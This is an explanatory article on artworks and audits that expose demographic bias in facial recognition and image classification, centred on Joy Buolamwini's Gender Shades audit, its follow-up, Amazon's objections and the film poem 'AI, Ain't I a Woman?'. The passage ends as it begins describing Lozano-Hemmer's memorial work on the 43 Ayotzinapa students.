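# Artworks that expose bias in facial recognition and image classification

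## How systems that read faces and pictures treat groups unequally

Facial recognition and image classification are branches of computer vision, the use of computers to extract information from photographs and video. Police forces use this software to search databases of faces, phones use it to recognise their owners, and photo apps use it to sort albums. Since about 2010, some artists have used the same software, or built their own versions, to analyse gallery visitors, archives and themselves and show how it goes wrong.

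Artworks about facial recognition and image classification deal with two faults, both called "bias". The first is that many systems make more errors on some groups of people than on others. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini measured this in a 2018 audit, Gender Shades, and also made a film poem about it. The second is that the categories a system sorts people into can be prejudiced. ImageNet Roulette (2019), by the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford, labelled visitors' portraits with insults. The two faults have different causes, and a repair for one may not correct the other.

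### Four tasks

In everyday speech, "facial recognition" refers to several tasks. *Facial Recognition Technologies*, a primer for lay readers (Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020), sorts them by what they determine: whether a picture contains a face, what kind of face it is, or whose it is.

Face detection software locates any faces in an image and draws a box around each one, without identifying anyone. It can miss a face or box a patch of background. A missed face matters because later steps usually work on the contents of the box. *Computer vision in tactical artificial intelligence art* (Dejan Grba, 2024) describes *Nonfacial Mirror* (2013), a work by the duo Shinseungback Kimyonghun that consists almost entirely of detection. A motor turns a bathroom mirror away whenever either of two detection programs finds a human face in front of it, so visitors can look at themselves only if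 both programs miss them.

To establish identity, face matching software turns a detected face into a list of numbers, called a faceprint, and computes how similar it is to another faceprint. Verification compares a face with one stored face, as a phone does with its owner's, while a search compares it with many, such as a police force's custody photographs. Two pictures of the same person never give exactly the same faceprint, so somebody has to choose a threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a match. A false match occurs when the faceprints of two different people score above that threshold. Buolamwini and colleagues point out that the correct answer to a search can be "none of the above".

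Face analysis estimates a trait from a face, such as gender, age or emotion. The primer warns that the label "happy" usually means the system has found a smile, and that many such systems learned from expressions performed by paid actors.

Image classification, the most general of the four, assigns a picture one or more labels from a list, such as "bridegroom" or "sports car". Much face analysis is image classification applied to a cropped face, and it has the same weaknesses.

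### How a classifier learns, and why it always answers

A program learns to recognise a beekeeper from a training set, a large collection of labelled pictures, rather than from rules a programmer writes. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that used 143 labels for kinds of people from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled internet pictures. Each label had 1,000 pictures: 700 for training, 100 for checking progress and 200 for the final test. The network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, computed a score for every label on each training picture. A training procedure compared these scores with the picture's ImageNet label and adjusted the numbers slightly so that this label would score higher next time. After 90 passes through the training set, the network picked the ImageNet label for 55.9% of the test pictures, compared with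 less than 1% expected from random guessing.

Those 143 labels form a closed label set, a fixed list from which the classifier must choose even when nothing on it fits. That it always chooses is a matter of arithmetic. A classifier of this kind computes a raw score $z_i$ for each label, which can be any number, and converts the scores into percentages with a standard formula:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

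The results are all above zero and add up to 100%, whatever the picture shows. Suppose the labels are cat, dog and horse, the picture shows a teapot, and the raw scores are 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5. The formula gives 60%, 27% and 13%, so the screen shows "cat, 60%". Subtracting ten from every score, as if the picture looked far less like all three animals, would leave the percentages unchanged because the subtraction cancels out. The 60% therefore compares "cat" only with the other two labels and doesn't measure whether any of the three fits the picture. A designer can choose to add a "none of these" label, or to score each label separately and ignore the weak scores.

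Grba recounts that for *Decisive Camera* (2017–2018), Sebastian Schmieg invited people to sort pictures from the archive of the Photographers' Gallery into four categories: Problem, Solution, Past and Future. The resulting classifier gives any picture a visitor uploads a percentage for each category. If someone uploads a photograph of their lunch, nobody would mistake its Problem score for a finding about the lunch. Alexander Peterhaensel's *Smile to Vote* (2017–2019) is a polling booth that compares the visitor's face with portraits of party members and candidates, displays a bar chart of the resemblance to each party, and prints a voting receipt. This work is less comfortable because political parties are sensible labels and the chart looks like an opinion poll, even though inferring a vote from a face is absurd. The chart does not show that inference.

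A classifier that does well on pictures it has never processed before has learned something real, but not necessarily what the label names. Yang and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily each label called up a mental image. "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, got only 2.5, yet the network scored 89% on it. The search engines that supplied the pictures had returned ancient artefacts, some with no person in them, and the workers who checked the pictures had not removed them. The network had learned to pick out unusual objects and distinctive colours. The test could not reveal this because its pictures came from the same searches. The pictures for "conversational partner" did show people in conversation, but the network scored only 20.5% on that label.

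### Uneven accuracy

A system might make errors on 1% of the faces from one group and 30% of the faces from another. In a test of 900 faces from the first group and 100 from the second, it would make 9 errors and 30 errors, an overall error rate of 3.9%. Its maker could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 96.1%, even though about three quarters of the errors fall on a tenth of the people. In a test of 500 faces from each group, the same system's error rate would be 15.5%. Because the overall rate reflects the mix of faces in the test at least as much as it reflects the software, an audit, a systematic test of a system's errors on a known set of cases, has to count each group's errors separately.

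In a test for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) examined the face search that police run on the Police National Database. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, at a lower setting the search wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The error rate was therefore 100 times as high for Asian subjects as for white subjects, and nearly 140 times as high for Black subjects. Tom Quinn reported that the data protection regulator asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity".

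The figures have two limits, which are that they apply to that lower setting and that the software was old. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* dates the software's release to 2020 and notes several updates since. The software's age is a weak defence, because police were still using the 2020 version when the results came out in December 2025. In slides with data up to 2026, Grother, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes the field's broad gains in accuracy but also lists the use of legacy algorithms as a risk. Newer software has not closed the gap either. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that the ranking of the best verification systems keeps changing while the differences between groups remain.

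NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives separate causes for group differences in the two kinds of error. Failures to link two photographs of the same person depend heavily on picture quality, which suffers when there is too little light on dark skin, too much on fair skin, or a camera that nobody adjusted for a very tall or very short person. False matches happen even with pristine portraits. One possible cause is a training set with too few pictures of a group. Similarity scores between different members of that group can then be higher than for other people, so more pairs of strangers clear the same threshold.

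Photography rendered dark skin poorly long before facial recognition software existed. In Revista ZUM's *A Matter of Skin* (2016), the communication scholar Lorna Roth recounts how Kodak designed the light-sensitive coating of its ordinary film to favour lighter skin. Photo labs adjusted their prints against "Shirley cards", reference portraits of a light-skinned woman that often bore the word "normal". In school photographs from the 1950s, darker children lost their features while the lighter children beside them came out overexposed. Parents complained, but according to Kodak's own executives, the company acted in the 1960s and 1970s because a chocolate maker's advertisements could not show the difference between dark and milk chocolate, and furniture manufacturers were unhappy with how their wood grain looked. In 2013, the artists Adam Broomberg and Oliver Chanarin made *To Photograph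 the Details of a Dark Horse in Low Light*, whose title borrows a phrase Kodak used for its improved film. *Interrogating AI Bias through Digital Art* (Gaskins, 2022) describes how they loaded a Polaroid camera with film stock from the 1950s to the 1970s and showed how badly it rendered dark skin.

The same mistake then appeared in how digital cameras detected faces. Roth mentions a 2009 Hewlett-Packard webcam that tracked light-skinned faces but did not respond to darker ones, and a 2010 Nikon camera that kept showing Asian users a message asking whether someone had blinked.

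Writers disagree about whether anybody meant this to happen. Arns (2022), in *Can Artificial Intelligence be biased?*, attributes the failure on other skin colours to a conscious decision and rejects technical explanations such as dim lighting. Roth, who interviewed technical staff at Kodak and at television networks, attributes it to designers who had little awareness of race and tested their products on too narrow a range of people. NIST's explanation includes lighting as a real cause, so Arns's claim looks too strong, although people did choose the default exposure and the test group. The chocolate story also fits Roth's explanation better, because Kodak was able to fix its film and eventually did so when a large customer complained.

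### Prejudice in the labels

Even if a developer solved all these problems and error rates were equal for everyone, a classifier could still have labels that can't be judged from a picture. Yang and colleagues give the example of "philanthropist", asking whether anyone could identify one from an image. Nobody could, because giving money away doesn't change a person's face. A classifier with that label will still assign it to some people and not others, and the difference must come from something in the pictures.

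Image classifiers probably learn what a "philanthropist" looks like from search engine results. Yang and colleagues observe that search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word, so a search for "Bahamian" brings up people in traditional costume. A search for "philanthropist" would presumably bring up rich people at formal dinners. A classifier trained on those pictures would apply the label to people in dinner jackets, but never to a cleaner who gives away a tenth of her wages. It could do this consistently for every group and still score very well on a test that used more pictures from the same search. Extra training pictures would not help, because the prejudice lies in the decision to treat philanthropy as something visible, which a developer makes before collecting any photographs.

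An auditor can count a face-matching system's mistakes because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. A photograph doesn't show whether someone is a "philanthropist", so an error rate for that label measures only agreement with whoever did the labelling. Arns makes much the same distinction between training sets that leave people out and annotations that are themselves loaded. Better photographs and broader training sets can reduce uneven accuracy, while the obvious repair for category prejudice is to delete the label.

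Some systems both make more errors on one group than another and use labels that don't fit everyone. An auditor can count how often a gender classifier errs on darker and lighter faces, and may find a large gap. Closing that gap would not help a person whom neither of the classifier's two labels describes.

### The assumptions every learner needs

Engineers also use the word "bias" in a sense that implies no prejudice. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules. A program trained on 700 pictures of beekeepers could adopt the rule that only those 700 pictures show beekeepers, and the rule would fit all of its training data. To recognize beekeepers in new pictures, the program needs a prior assumption about which rules are more plausible, called an inductive bias. Yang and colleagues built one in by having their program flip training pictures from left to right at random, which amounts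 to assuming that a mirror image deserves the same label. This assumption is more sensible for pictures of beekeepers than for road signs.

Simpler vision programs, which don't learn from labelled pictures, also rest on assumptions. Levin (2004) argues in *Computer Vision for Artists and Designers* that no vision algorithm works on every possible input. One common technique finds people by detecting pixels that change between frames. It works well on the Tour de France but poorly in a waiting room, where people sit still.

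The prejudices that artists and critics object to come from past pictures and labels. They differ from inductive biases, which are assumptions built into a system, though Grba lists "inductive biases and prejudices" together among the subjects of this art. Even a neutral assumption can affect some people more than others. Another technique in Levin's survey stores a picture of the empty room and marks whatever differs from it, so it needs contrast between the visitor and the wall. In front of a dark wall, it is likely to lose visitors with dark skin first.

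Yang and colleagues add that a model's simplifying assumptions can amplify a bias in its data. For example, suppose 70 of every 100 training pictures of people in kitchens show women, and a new kitchen picture is too blurred to tell. A model that answered "woman" 70% of the time would be right in 58% of such cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while one that always answered "woman" would be right in 70%. Training for accuracy therefore favours always answering "woman", which turns a 70% share of women in the training pictures into a 100% share in the answers for blurred ones.

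### From surveillance art to tactical art

Tactical art criticises a technology or an institution by intervening in it with its own tools. The name goes back to the French thinker Michel de Certeau, who contrasted the strategies of those who run a system with the tactics of people who have to operate inside it. Grba traces the branch that uses computer vision to the surveillance art of the 1970s to the 1990s, when closed-circuit cameras were spreading and artists began using them to criticise surveillance. In a 1973 installation, Peter Weibel arranged cameras and monitors so that visitors could never see their own faces. Few of these artists used computer vision, which was hard to get and operate. One exception was *Suicide Box* (1996) by the Bureau of Inverse Technology, in which a camera near the Golden Gate Bridge recorded only when its software registered vertical motion. According to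 the artists, it captured 17 suicides in 100 days, while the port authority counted 13. Grba thinks that surveillance art impressed audiences and academics but that its political success was "arguably negligible".

The tools got cheaper after 2000. Levin, an artist and programmer, credits open-source code, faster processors and the falling price of video equipment with opening up a field that had mostly served the military and the police. OpenCV, Intel's library of ready-made vision routines, was the best-known free toolkit, and CDM's *Processing tutorials getting started with video processing via OpenCV* recommended it to artists as the best place to start. David Rokeby's *Sorting Daemon* (2003), a response to automated profiling in the "war on terrorism", monitored a street, cut out the figures of passers-by and sorted them into swatches of colour. In the same year, Christian Moeller hired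 six actresses for *Cheese* to hold a smile for up to an hour and a half while an emotion recognition system scored it. An alarm sounded whenever the score dropped too low, prompting them to show more sincerity. Moeller needed a university laboratory in San Diego for the software, but Peterhaensel was able to use OpenCV when he took up the idea fourteen years later in *Smile to Vote*.

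## Joy Buolamwini's audit and her film poem

### The white mask

Ready-made vision software let artists add face tracking to a project without knowing whose faces the software had been trained on. Joy Buolamwini encountered the consequences in 2015, in her first year as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. For a course in which students turned ideas from science fiction into working objects, she built *Aspire Mirror*, a half-silvered mirror fixed over a computer screen. Viewers see their reflection with an animal's face or a quotation laid over it. Buolamwini's account of the project, *Aspire Mirror*, lists an ordinary Logitech webcam among the parts, along with Beyond Reality Face, a face-tracking library that was meant to keep the picture lined up with the viewer's head. Viewers could also put on the face of the tennis player Serena Williams, according to MIT Media Lab's *Bias in facial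 recognition isn’t hard to discover*.

The tracker kept losing Buolamwini's face. In an essay for a 2019 exhibition at the Barbican Centre in London, reproduced in Google Arts & Culture's *Joy Buolamwini*, she recalls coming back from a party with a white Halloween mask. She put it on as a last resort, and a lion appeared in the mirror. When she took the mask off, the software lost her again, though it found her lighter-skinned colleagues almost at once. She recruited a volunteer with lighter skin for the class demonstration.

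She reused the code in *UpBeat Walls*, a team project that let people paint trails of smiley faces on a wall by moving their heads, and darker-skinned users struggled with that too. MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems* traces the discovery to this second work. Which work revealed the problem first hardly matters, since both used the same software. If anything, the wall is better evidence than the mirror, because it failed for several people rather than one.

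Buolamwini argues that the software had learned what a face looks like from mostly light-skinned examples, so a white mask fitted the pattern better than her face did. She may well be right, but the mirror can't show this, because white plastic also reflects more light into a cheap webcam than dark skin does, and poor exposure causes failures too. Telling the two explanations apart would require testing many faces in good light and counting the errors.

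For a while she found the problem frustrating but not urgent. Then, in 2016, researchers at Georgetown Law estimated in *The Perpetual Line-Up* that the faces of more than 117 million American adults were in databases police could search, using software nobody had audited for accuracy. Buolamwini told the story of the mask in a TED talk that year. Expecting people to check her claims, she ran her TED profile picture through several companies' systems. Most didn't detect her face, and those that did labelled her male.

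### Building the test

Buolamwini's systematic audit became her master's thesis and then a paper with Timnit Gebru, who worked at Microsoft Research. Microsoft was one of the companies they tested. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined gender classification, a kind of face analysis in which software labels a face "female" or "male". According to the MIT Media Lab's account, performance is easy to assess statistically because there are only two possible answers.

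The existing collections of test pictures were too unbalanced for the audit. IJB-A, a US government benchmark meant to be geographically varied, had 500 subjects, of whom only 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. A classifier could have mistaken a third of these women for men, classified everyone else correctly, and still scored 98.5%. Adience, a public collection for testing gender and age classifiers, was larger but no better balanced. Lighter-skinned people made up 86.2% of the subjects whom Buolamwini and Gebru could label.

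So they assembled their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament:

| Country | Portraits | Darker-skinned |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 437 | 79.2% |
| Senegal | 149 | 100% |
| Rwanda | 75 | 100% |
| Sweden | 349 | 4.9% |
| Finland | 197 | 1.0% |
| Iceland | 63 | 0% |

Parliamentarians are public figures with known names, and their governments publish the portraits under permissive licences. These six countries also rank high for the share of women in parliament, so the collection is reasonably balanced between men (55.4%) and women (44.6%). The pictures are easy to classify because the sitters face the camera in fairly even light and either smile or look neutral. Buolamwini and Gebru call the sample optimistic for that reason and expect higher error rates on everyday photographs.

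They sorted people by skin type instead of race, because skin tone varies widely within a racial category and the categories differ from country to country. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types and is used by dermatologists to judge the risk of skin cancer. Three annotators labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist gave the definitive skin type. Three of the six types can apply to people whom others see as white, which leaves the other three to cover most of the world. For the main results, they merged types I to III into "lighter" (681 people) and types IV to VI into "darker" (589 people), so that an error of one type would rarely put anyone in the wrong group.

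The annotators labeled gender based on names, titles such as Ms or Mr, and appearance. Buolamwini and Gebru describe dividing gender into female and male as reductionist, but the companies' software offered only those two labels. None of the companies explained whether its software was supposed to detect gender identity or biological sex.

The three products were Microsoft's Face API, IBM's Watson Visual Recognition, and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. A programmer could rent any of them over the internet, send in a photograph and get labels back, so the researchers needed no inside access. They included Face++ partly because earlier work had found that face recognition systems from Asian countries did better on Asian faces and Western ones did better on Western faces. The benchmark included no Asian country, so it could hardly settle whether the same pattern holds for gender classification.

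### Who was misclassified

The tests took place in April and May 2017. These are the error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru report:

| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The systems were 88% to 94% accurate overall, but much less accurate on darker-skinned women (first column). For this group, IBM's product and Face++ reduced errors by less than a third compared with a coin toss, which would misclassify 50%. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark but accounted for more than 60% of each system's errors. Buolamwini writes in the Barbican essay that error rates reached 47% for the women with the darkest skin.

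People usually quote the audit as "0.8% against 34.7%", which compares the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men (from Face++) with the highest for darker-skinned women (from IBM). The widest gap within one product was IBM's, at 34.4 percentage points.

Splitting the results by skin type alone would have hidden much of this. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people overall, but the rate was 34.5% for the women and 0.7% for the men. Darker-skinned men were the group that Face++ classified most accurately. Splitting by gender alone would also have hidden large differences. Microsoft's error rate for women was 10.7%, but its system made hardly any errors on lighter-skinned women and misclassified one in five darker-skinned women.

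The 34.7% is the share of darker-skinned women whom IBM's software labelled male. The paper formally defines the error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", which would normally mean the share of men among the faces labelled female, but its results don't fit that definition. It reports that Microsoft's software made no errors on men in the South African portraits, so every face labelled female must have belonged to a woman and the positive predictive value for women should be 100%. The paper gives 76.2% for darker-skinned women. That figure makes sense only as the proportion of those women whom the software labelled correctly, which is also how nearly everyone has read it.

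European parliaments had published sharper pictures with less variation in pose than Rwanda and Senegal had, so the photography might have caused some of the gap in error rates. The South African portraits helped test this because they were sharp and consistently lit, and showed the widest range of skin types of any parliament in the collection. In this subset, the error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, close to the results for the whole collection. All three products made no errors on the lighter-skinned women. The subset has only about 27 portraits of them, so the true error rate could be a few per cent, but it is very unlikely to be as high as 24%.

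Photographic quality therefore doesn't explain the gap, and skin colour may explain only part of it. The audit gives good evidence of which groups were misclassified most often, but much weaker evidence of why. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with facial proportions, or with ways of presenting as a woman, that were rare in the companies' training sets. A classifier that had learned to associate women with long, straight hair would misclassify a woman with a shaved head whatever the lighting.

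### The second test

On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent their paper to the three companies with the companies' names removed. *The New York Times* reported the results in February 2018 under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". The audit had not tested facial recognition in the sense of matching one face with another, and the headline's confusion on this point mattered later.

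Six months after that article, in August 2018, Buolamwini repeated the test with Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher from the University of Toronto, using the same portraits. Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, found that all three companies had released new versions. They also tested Amazon's product, Rekognition, which Amazon was promoting to police forces, and one from Kairos, a small face recognition company. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

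| System | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

No system misclassified more than about 0.5% of the lighter-skinned men. Overall error rates were 8.66% for Amazon and 6.60% for Kairos. The three original companies' overall error rates fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, and their better results for darker-skinned women had not made results worse for any other group.

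The second test used the same portraits, with the same lighting, yet Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned women fell by more than 90%. This largely answers the question the mirror left open, because the source of those errors was something the company could change in its software or training set. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the paper, and the other two companies took a little over six months.

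There is some evidence that the publicity caused the improvement. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, scored in 2018 roughly as the named companies had scored in 2017. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving too. IBM and Microsoft provided better evidence when they both referred to Gender Shades in announcing their updates. According to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019), a "very fruitful relationship" with Buolamwini informed IBM's new collection of a million face images. IBM took the pictures from the photo site Flickr, whose users had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. The founder of Kairos had also responded publicly to the first audit and took a personal interest in the problem as a minority founder, but his product still misclassified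 more than a fifth of darker-skinned women.

The improved scores may overstate how much better the products became. The researchers had not released the benchmark, but the paper describes it well enough for a company to rebuild it from parliamentary websites and tune a product to those faces. The error rate also excludes any photograph in which the software found no face, so a product that missed half of all darker-skinned women and correctly classified the other half would have an error rate of zero for that group. The failure to detect Buolamwini's face when she used *Aspire Mirror* would not count as an error either.

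### Amazon's objections

Amazon had the worst result and was the one company that disputed its result. The day after the second paper came out in January 2019, Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, called the paper misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

His main complaint was that the researchers had tested face analysis but drawn conclusions about face matching, a separate feature with different technology and training data. He was right on the narrow point that a gender error rate is not a false match rate, and newspapers had confused the two. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, made the same criticism of *The New York Times*, which had moved directly from the gender results to Amazon's sales to police.

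Buolamwini replied that any system that reads faces needs checking for bias, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Police can use a gender label to narrow a search, so an error in analysis can remove the right person from a list before any matching begins. Detection comes before both analysis and matching, and she pointed out that studies of face analysis often covered only the faces that the software had detected. This criticism also applies to her own figures. A gender error is not a false match, but these points make it reasonable to suspect the face-matching product of bias too. Later that year, NIST found large differences in false matches between demographic groups across most of the industry.

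Wood also objected that the paper did not give a confidence threshold. Confidence is the software's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and Buolamwini and Raji had counted every answer, however low the confidence. IBM reran the test on darker-skinned women, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, and reported an error rate of 3.46%. Buolamwini and Raji had measured 16.97%, and ITIF cited the difference as a reason to doubt the research. In the first audit, the confidence of IBM's software was close to 100% for lighter-skinned people and ranged down to about 75% for darker-skinned women. A 99% threshold would therefore discard answers about darker-skinned women much more often than answers about anyone else, and a programmer who needed an answer for every photograph would not get an error rate of 3.46%.

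Amazon advised police to use a 99% confidence threshold, but that advice concerned matching, the feature that Wood said the researchers had wrongly ignored. For analysis, he wrote in his post, people often accept lower confidence, for instance when they search a photo catalogue for sunglasses. His argument is inconsistent because it separates the two products and then uses the threshold for matching to defend analysis. Police also did not necessarily follow the advice. The sheriff's office of Washington County, an Amazon customer, told the news site Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." It later explained that it used the results only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

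Wood reported that an Amazon test on more than 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, found no significant difference in gender accuracy. Buolamwini answered that Amazon had released too little about the photographs for anyone to judge the result. The group labels are a particular weakness because "African American" covers a wide range of skin tones, so a product could do well on the group's average while failing its darkest-skinned women. The first audit had used the Fitzpatrick scale for this reason. Amazon also compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and got no false matches at the 99% threshold. A threshold that strict will also reject some true matches, and Wood does not say how many.

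His point about the date was stronger. Amazon had updated Rekognition in November 2018, three months after the test, so the 31.4% comes from a version the company had replaced by the time the paper appeared. Buolamwini asked how many customers had moved to the new version. Amazon's post doesn't give a number, so it's hard to know how much the update mattered outside the company. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* reports that around 45 researchers then published an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling the product to police.

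### "AI, Ain't I a Woman?"

By then Buolamwini had already put the findings into another form. Literary Hub's *AI, Ain’t I a Woman?*, an extract from her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*, describes how she came to it. Papers reached academics and engineers, but she also wanted to reach elected officials and people who would never read a paper. Her first attempt was the Black Panther Face Scorecard, for which Raji, then her intern, ran the faces of the superhero film's cast through five companies' systems. The software missed some of the actors and got the gender of others wrong. IBM's estimated Angela Bassett's age as 18 to 24 when she was in her late fifties. Colleagues laughed at the results, and Buolamwini thought this was because the characters were fictional.

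Buolamwini turned to real women for the film poem she released on 28 June 2018, between the two audits. It is about six Black Americans: Sojourner Truth, who escaped slavery and campaigned against it; the journalist Ida B. Wells; Shirley Chisholm, the first Black congresswoman; Michelle Obama; Oprah Winfrey; and Serena Williams. Raji ran widely used photographs of them through systems including those of IBM, Amazon and Microsoft. Buolamwini first drafted a script for an explanatory video, like the one she had made for Gender Shades. When she showed it to a teaching assistant from a film class, he asked whether she had thought of writing a poem.

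In the finished work, Buolamwini speaks the poem over pictures of the women and the labels that the software gave them. At the time, the companies' websites had free demonstrations that let anybody upload a photograph and see the result, and she recorded her screen as she used them. She calls these recordings "counter-demos", since a company stages a demonstration to show its product working. Google's software labelled Sojourner Truth "gentleman", and another system labelled Serena Williams "male". A photograph of Michelle Obama as a schoolgirl got the label "toupee", and the software found no face in a picture of the young Oprah Winfrey.

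Buolamwini (2018) gives the poem's full text in *AI, Ain't I A Woman?*, which takes its title from Sojourner Truth's 1851 speech. The poem is also ruder about the companies than it first appears. "The Amazonians peek through / Windows blocking Deep Blues / As Faces increment scars" alludes to Amazon, Microsoft's operating system and IBM's chess computer. "Faces increment" is presumably a programmer's joke about Face++, because "++" is the instruction to increment a number.

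An error table counts every mistake equally and doesn't show what a particular mistake means. Mislabeling Truth would add one to the count, as would mislabeling a Swedish member of parliament. But Truth's speech argued that she was due the same respect as other women, so the label "gentleman" is wrong about the very thing she was arguing. The label on Williams reminded Buolamwini of her own childhood, when people asked whether she was a boy or a girl, and her poem ties such errors to an old sentiment "that strong women are men".

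The poem also needs no annotators, because anyone who knows who Oprah Winfrey is can check the software's answer themselves. Gender Shades relied on names, titles and a dermatologist to establish the right answers, and a sceptical reader has to take those on trust.

The film includes two kinds of failure that the audits left out: faces that go undetected and hairstyles that have no label. After listing a wig, a bouffant and a toupee, Buolamwini asks, "Are there no words for our braids and our locks?" A list that includes "toupee" but not "braids" shows category prejudice, which Gender Shades could not measure because it tested for uneven accuracy.

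On its own, the film is weak evidence. Buolamwini chose the women and looked for failures. The film includes no white men for comparison, and viewers can't tell how many photographs the software read correctly. Truth and Wells lived in the nineteenth century, and software trained on modern pictures might do badly on old portraits of anybody. A determined person could probably find similar errors in photographs of famous white men.

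The audit provides the error rates that the film lacks, and they show that the poem's examples were easy to find because the failure was common. If six darker-skinned women each had the same 34.7% chance of an error that IBM's software showed on the parliamentarians, and the errors were independent, the probability that it would misclassify at least one of them would be $1 - 0.653^6$, or about 92%. For six lighter-skinned men, at 0.3% each, it would be about 2%. In her doctoral thesis, *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits*, Buolamwini (2022) describes the two works as complementary. The "algorithmic audit" gives evidence of systematic discrimination but doesn't show the harm to people, which the "evocative audit", her term for the poem, lets others witness.

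Buolamwini and Gebru write in their paper that the companies should close the gaps in error rates, which implies that a gender classifier could be acceptable if it worked equally well on everyone. A company could close those gaps with a better training set. The poem ends with a broader objection, "No label is worthy of our beauty," which a company could meet only by no longer labelling people.

In May 2019 Buolamwini took both arguments to a committee of the US House of Representatives. *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)* (Buolamwini, 2019) sets the accuracy figures beside a screenshot in which Microsoft's software describes Michelle Obama as a "young man". She asked Congress to halt police adoption of face recognition until it had rules in place, and to make those rules cover face analysis as well as matching. She also argued that even accurate systems could violate civil liberties.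 According to the Internet Health Report, only a handful of companies joined the Safe Face Pledge, which she had launched to commit them against lethal and lawless police uses of the technology.

The poem was later exhibited at Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Austria, and at the Barbican, according to EPIC's *Joy Buolamwini*. The feature documentary *Coded Bias* follows Buolamwini from the white mask to her campaign. Its central image, which no audit contains, is a woman who has to cover her face before a computer will detect it. The film was shown on television and Netflix and earned an Emmy nomination.

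### What the companies did next

The companies' documented responses to the audit, from 2018 and 2019, were mostly technical fixes. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii released new versions of their systems, and IBM released a dataset of a million faces. Microsoft set up an internal AI ethics committee in March 2018, and IBM published principles on trust and transparency that May. Both came soon after the audit, but the timing is the only evidence that the audit prompted them.

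Three companies withdrew or restricted their face recognition products in June 2020, two years after the first audit and during the protests over the police murder of George Floyd. IBM shut down its service and left the market, Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not allow police to use its products until Congress passed a law to regulate them. Microsoft's error rate could not have been the reason for its decision, because the gap between its best and worst groups had been down to 1.5 percentage points since August 2018. The companies were deciding whom to sell to, and the protests explain the timing much better than the audit does.

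The audit did contribute to the pressure that came before. Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to the FBI and two other federal agencies. Campaigners used its figures to argue for an end to police sales well before the companies agreed to one, even though the figures measured how accurately software guessed gender.

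Microsoft made the change that comes closest to the poem's last line. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, by the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, quotes the company's decision to stop offering a general-purpose system that "purports to infer" gender, age, emotional states and several other traits from a face. The League counts this as part of the audit's impact, but the quoted statement doesn't mention the audit. Microsoft's gender classifier had also scored best in the second test, so inaccuracy would be an odd reason to drop it. The word "purports" suggests a doubt about whether software should claim to read these things from a face at all, and the list includes smiles and make-up, which the audit didn't cover.

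The League also reported that IBM no longer produced any face recognition or analysis software, so two of the three products in the original table had been or were being withdrawn. The test is hard to repeat on their replacements because European data protection law now covers many of the parliamentarians' portraits and the League has stopped distributing the benchmark. It has instead released the three services' outputs from 2017, without the faces.

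## Artworks that force a face match

Buolamwini's audit and poem dealt with software that guesses traits from a face. Two other artworks deal with face search, which police use to identify people. Each compares visitors' faces with a small stored set that doesn't include them, so every match is false. Rafael Lozano-Hemmer made his as a memorial, and Jennifer Gradecki and Derek Curry made theirs as a joke about the police.

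### A search for 43 students

On 26 September 2014, 43 students of the Ayotzinapa teacher-training college disappeared in a mass kidnapping in Iguala, Mexico. Exactly six months later, the Mexican-Canadian artist Rafael Lozano-Hemmer released *Level of Confidence* (2015), a work about them. It describes the students as probably murdered and burnt, in a massacre that involved the government, the police and drug cartels.

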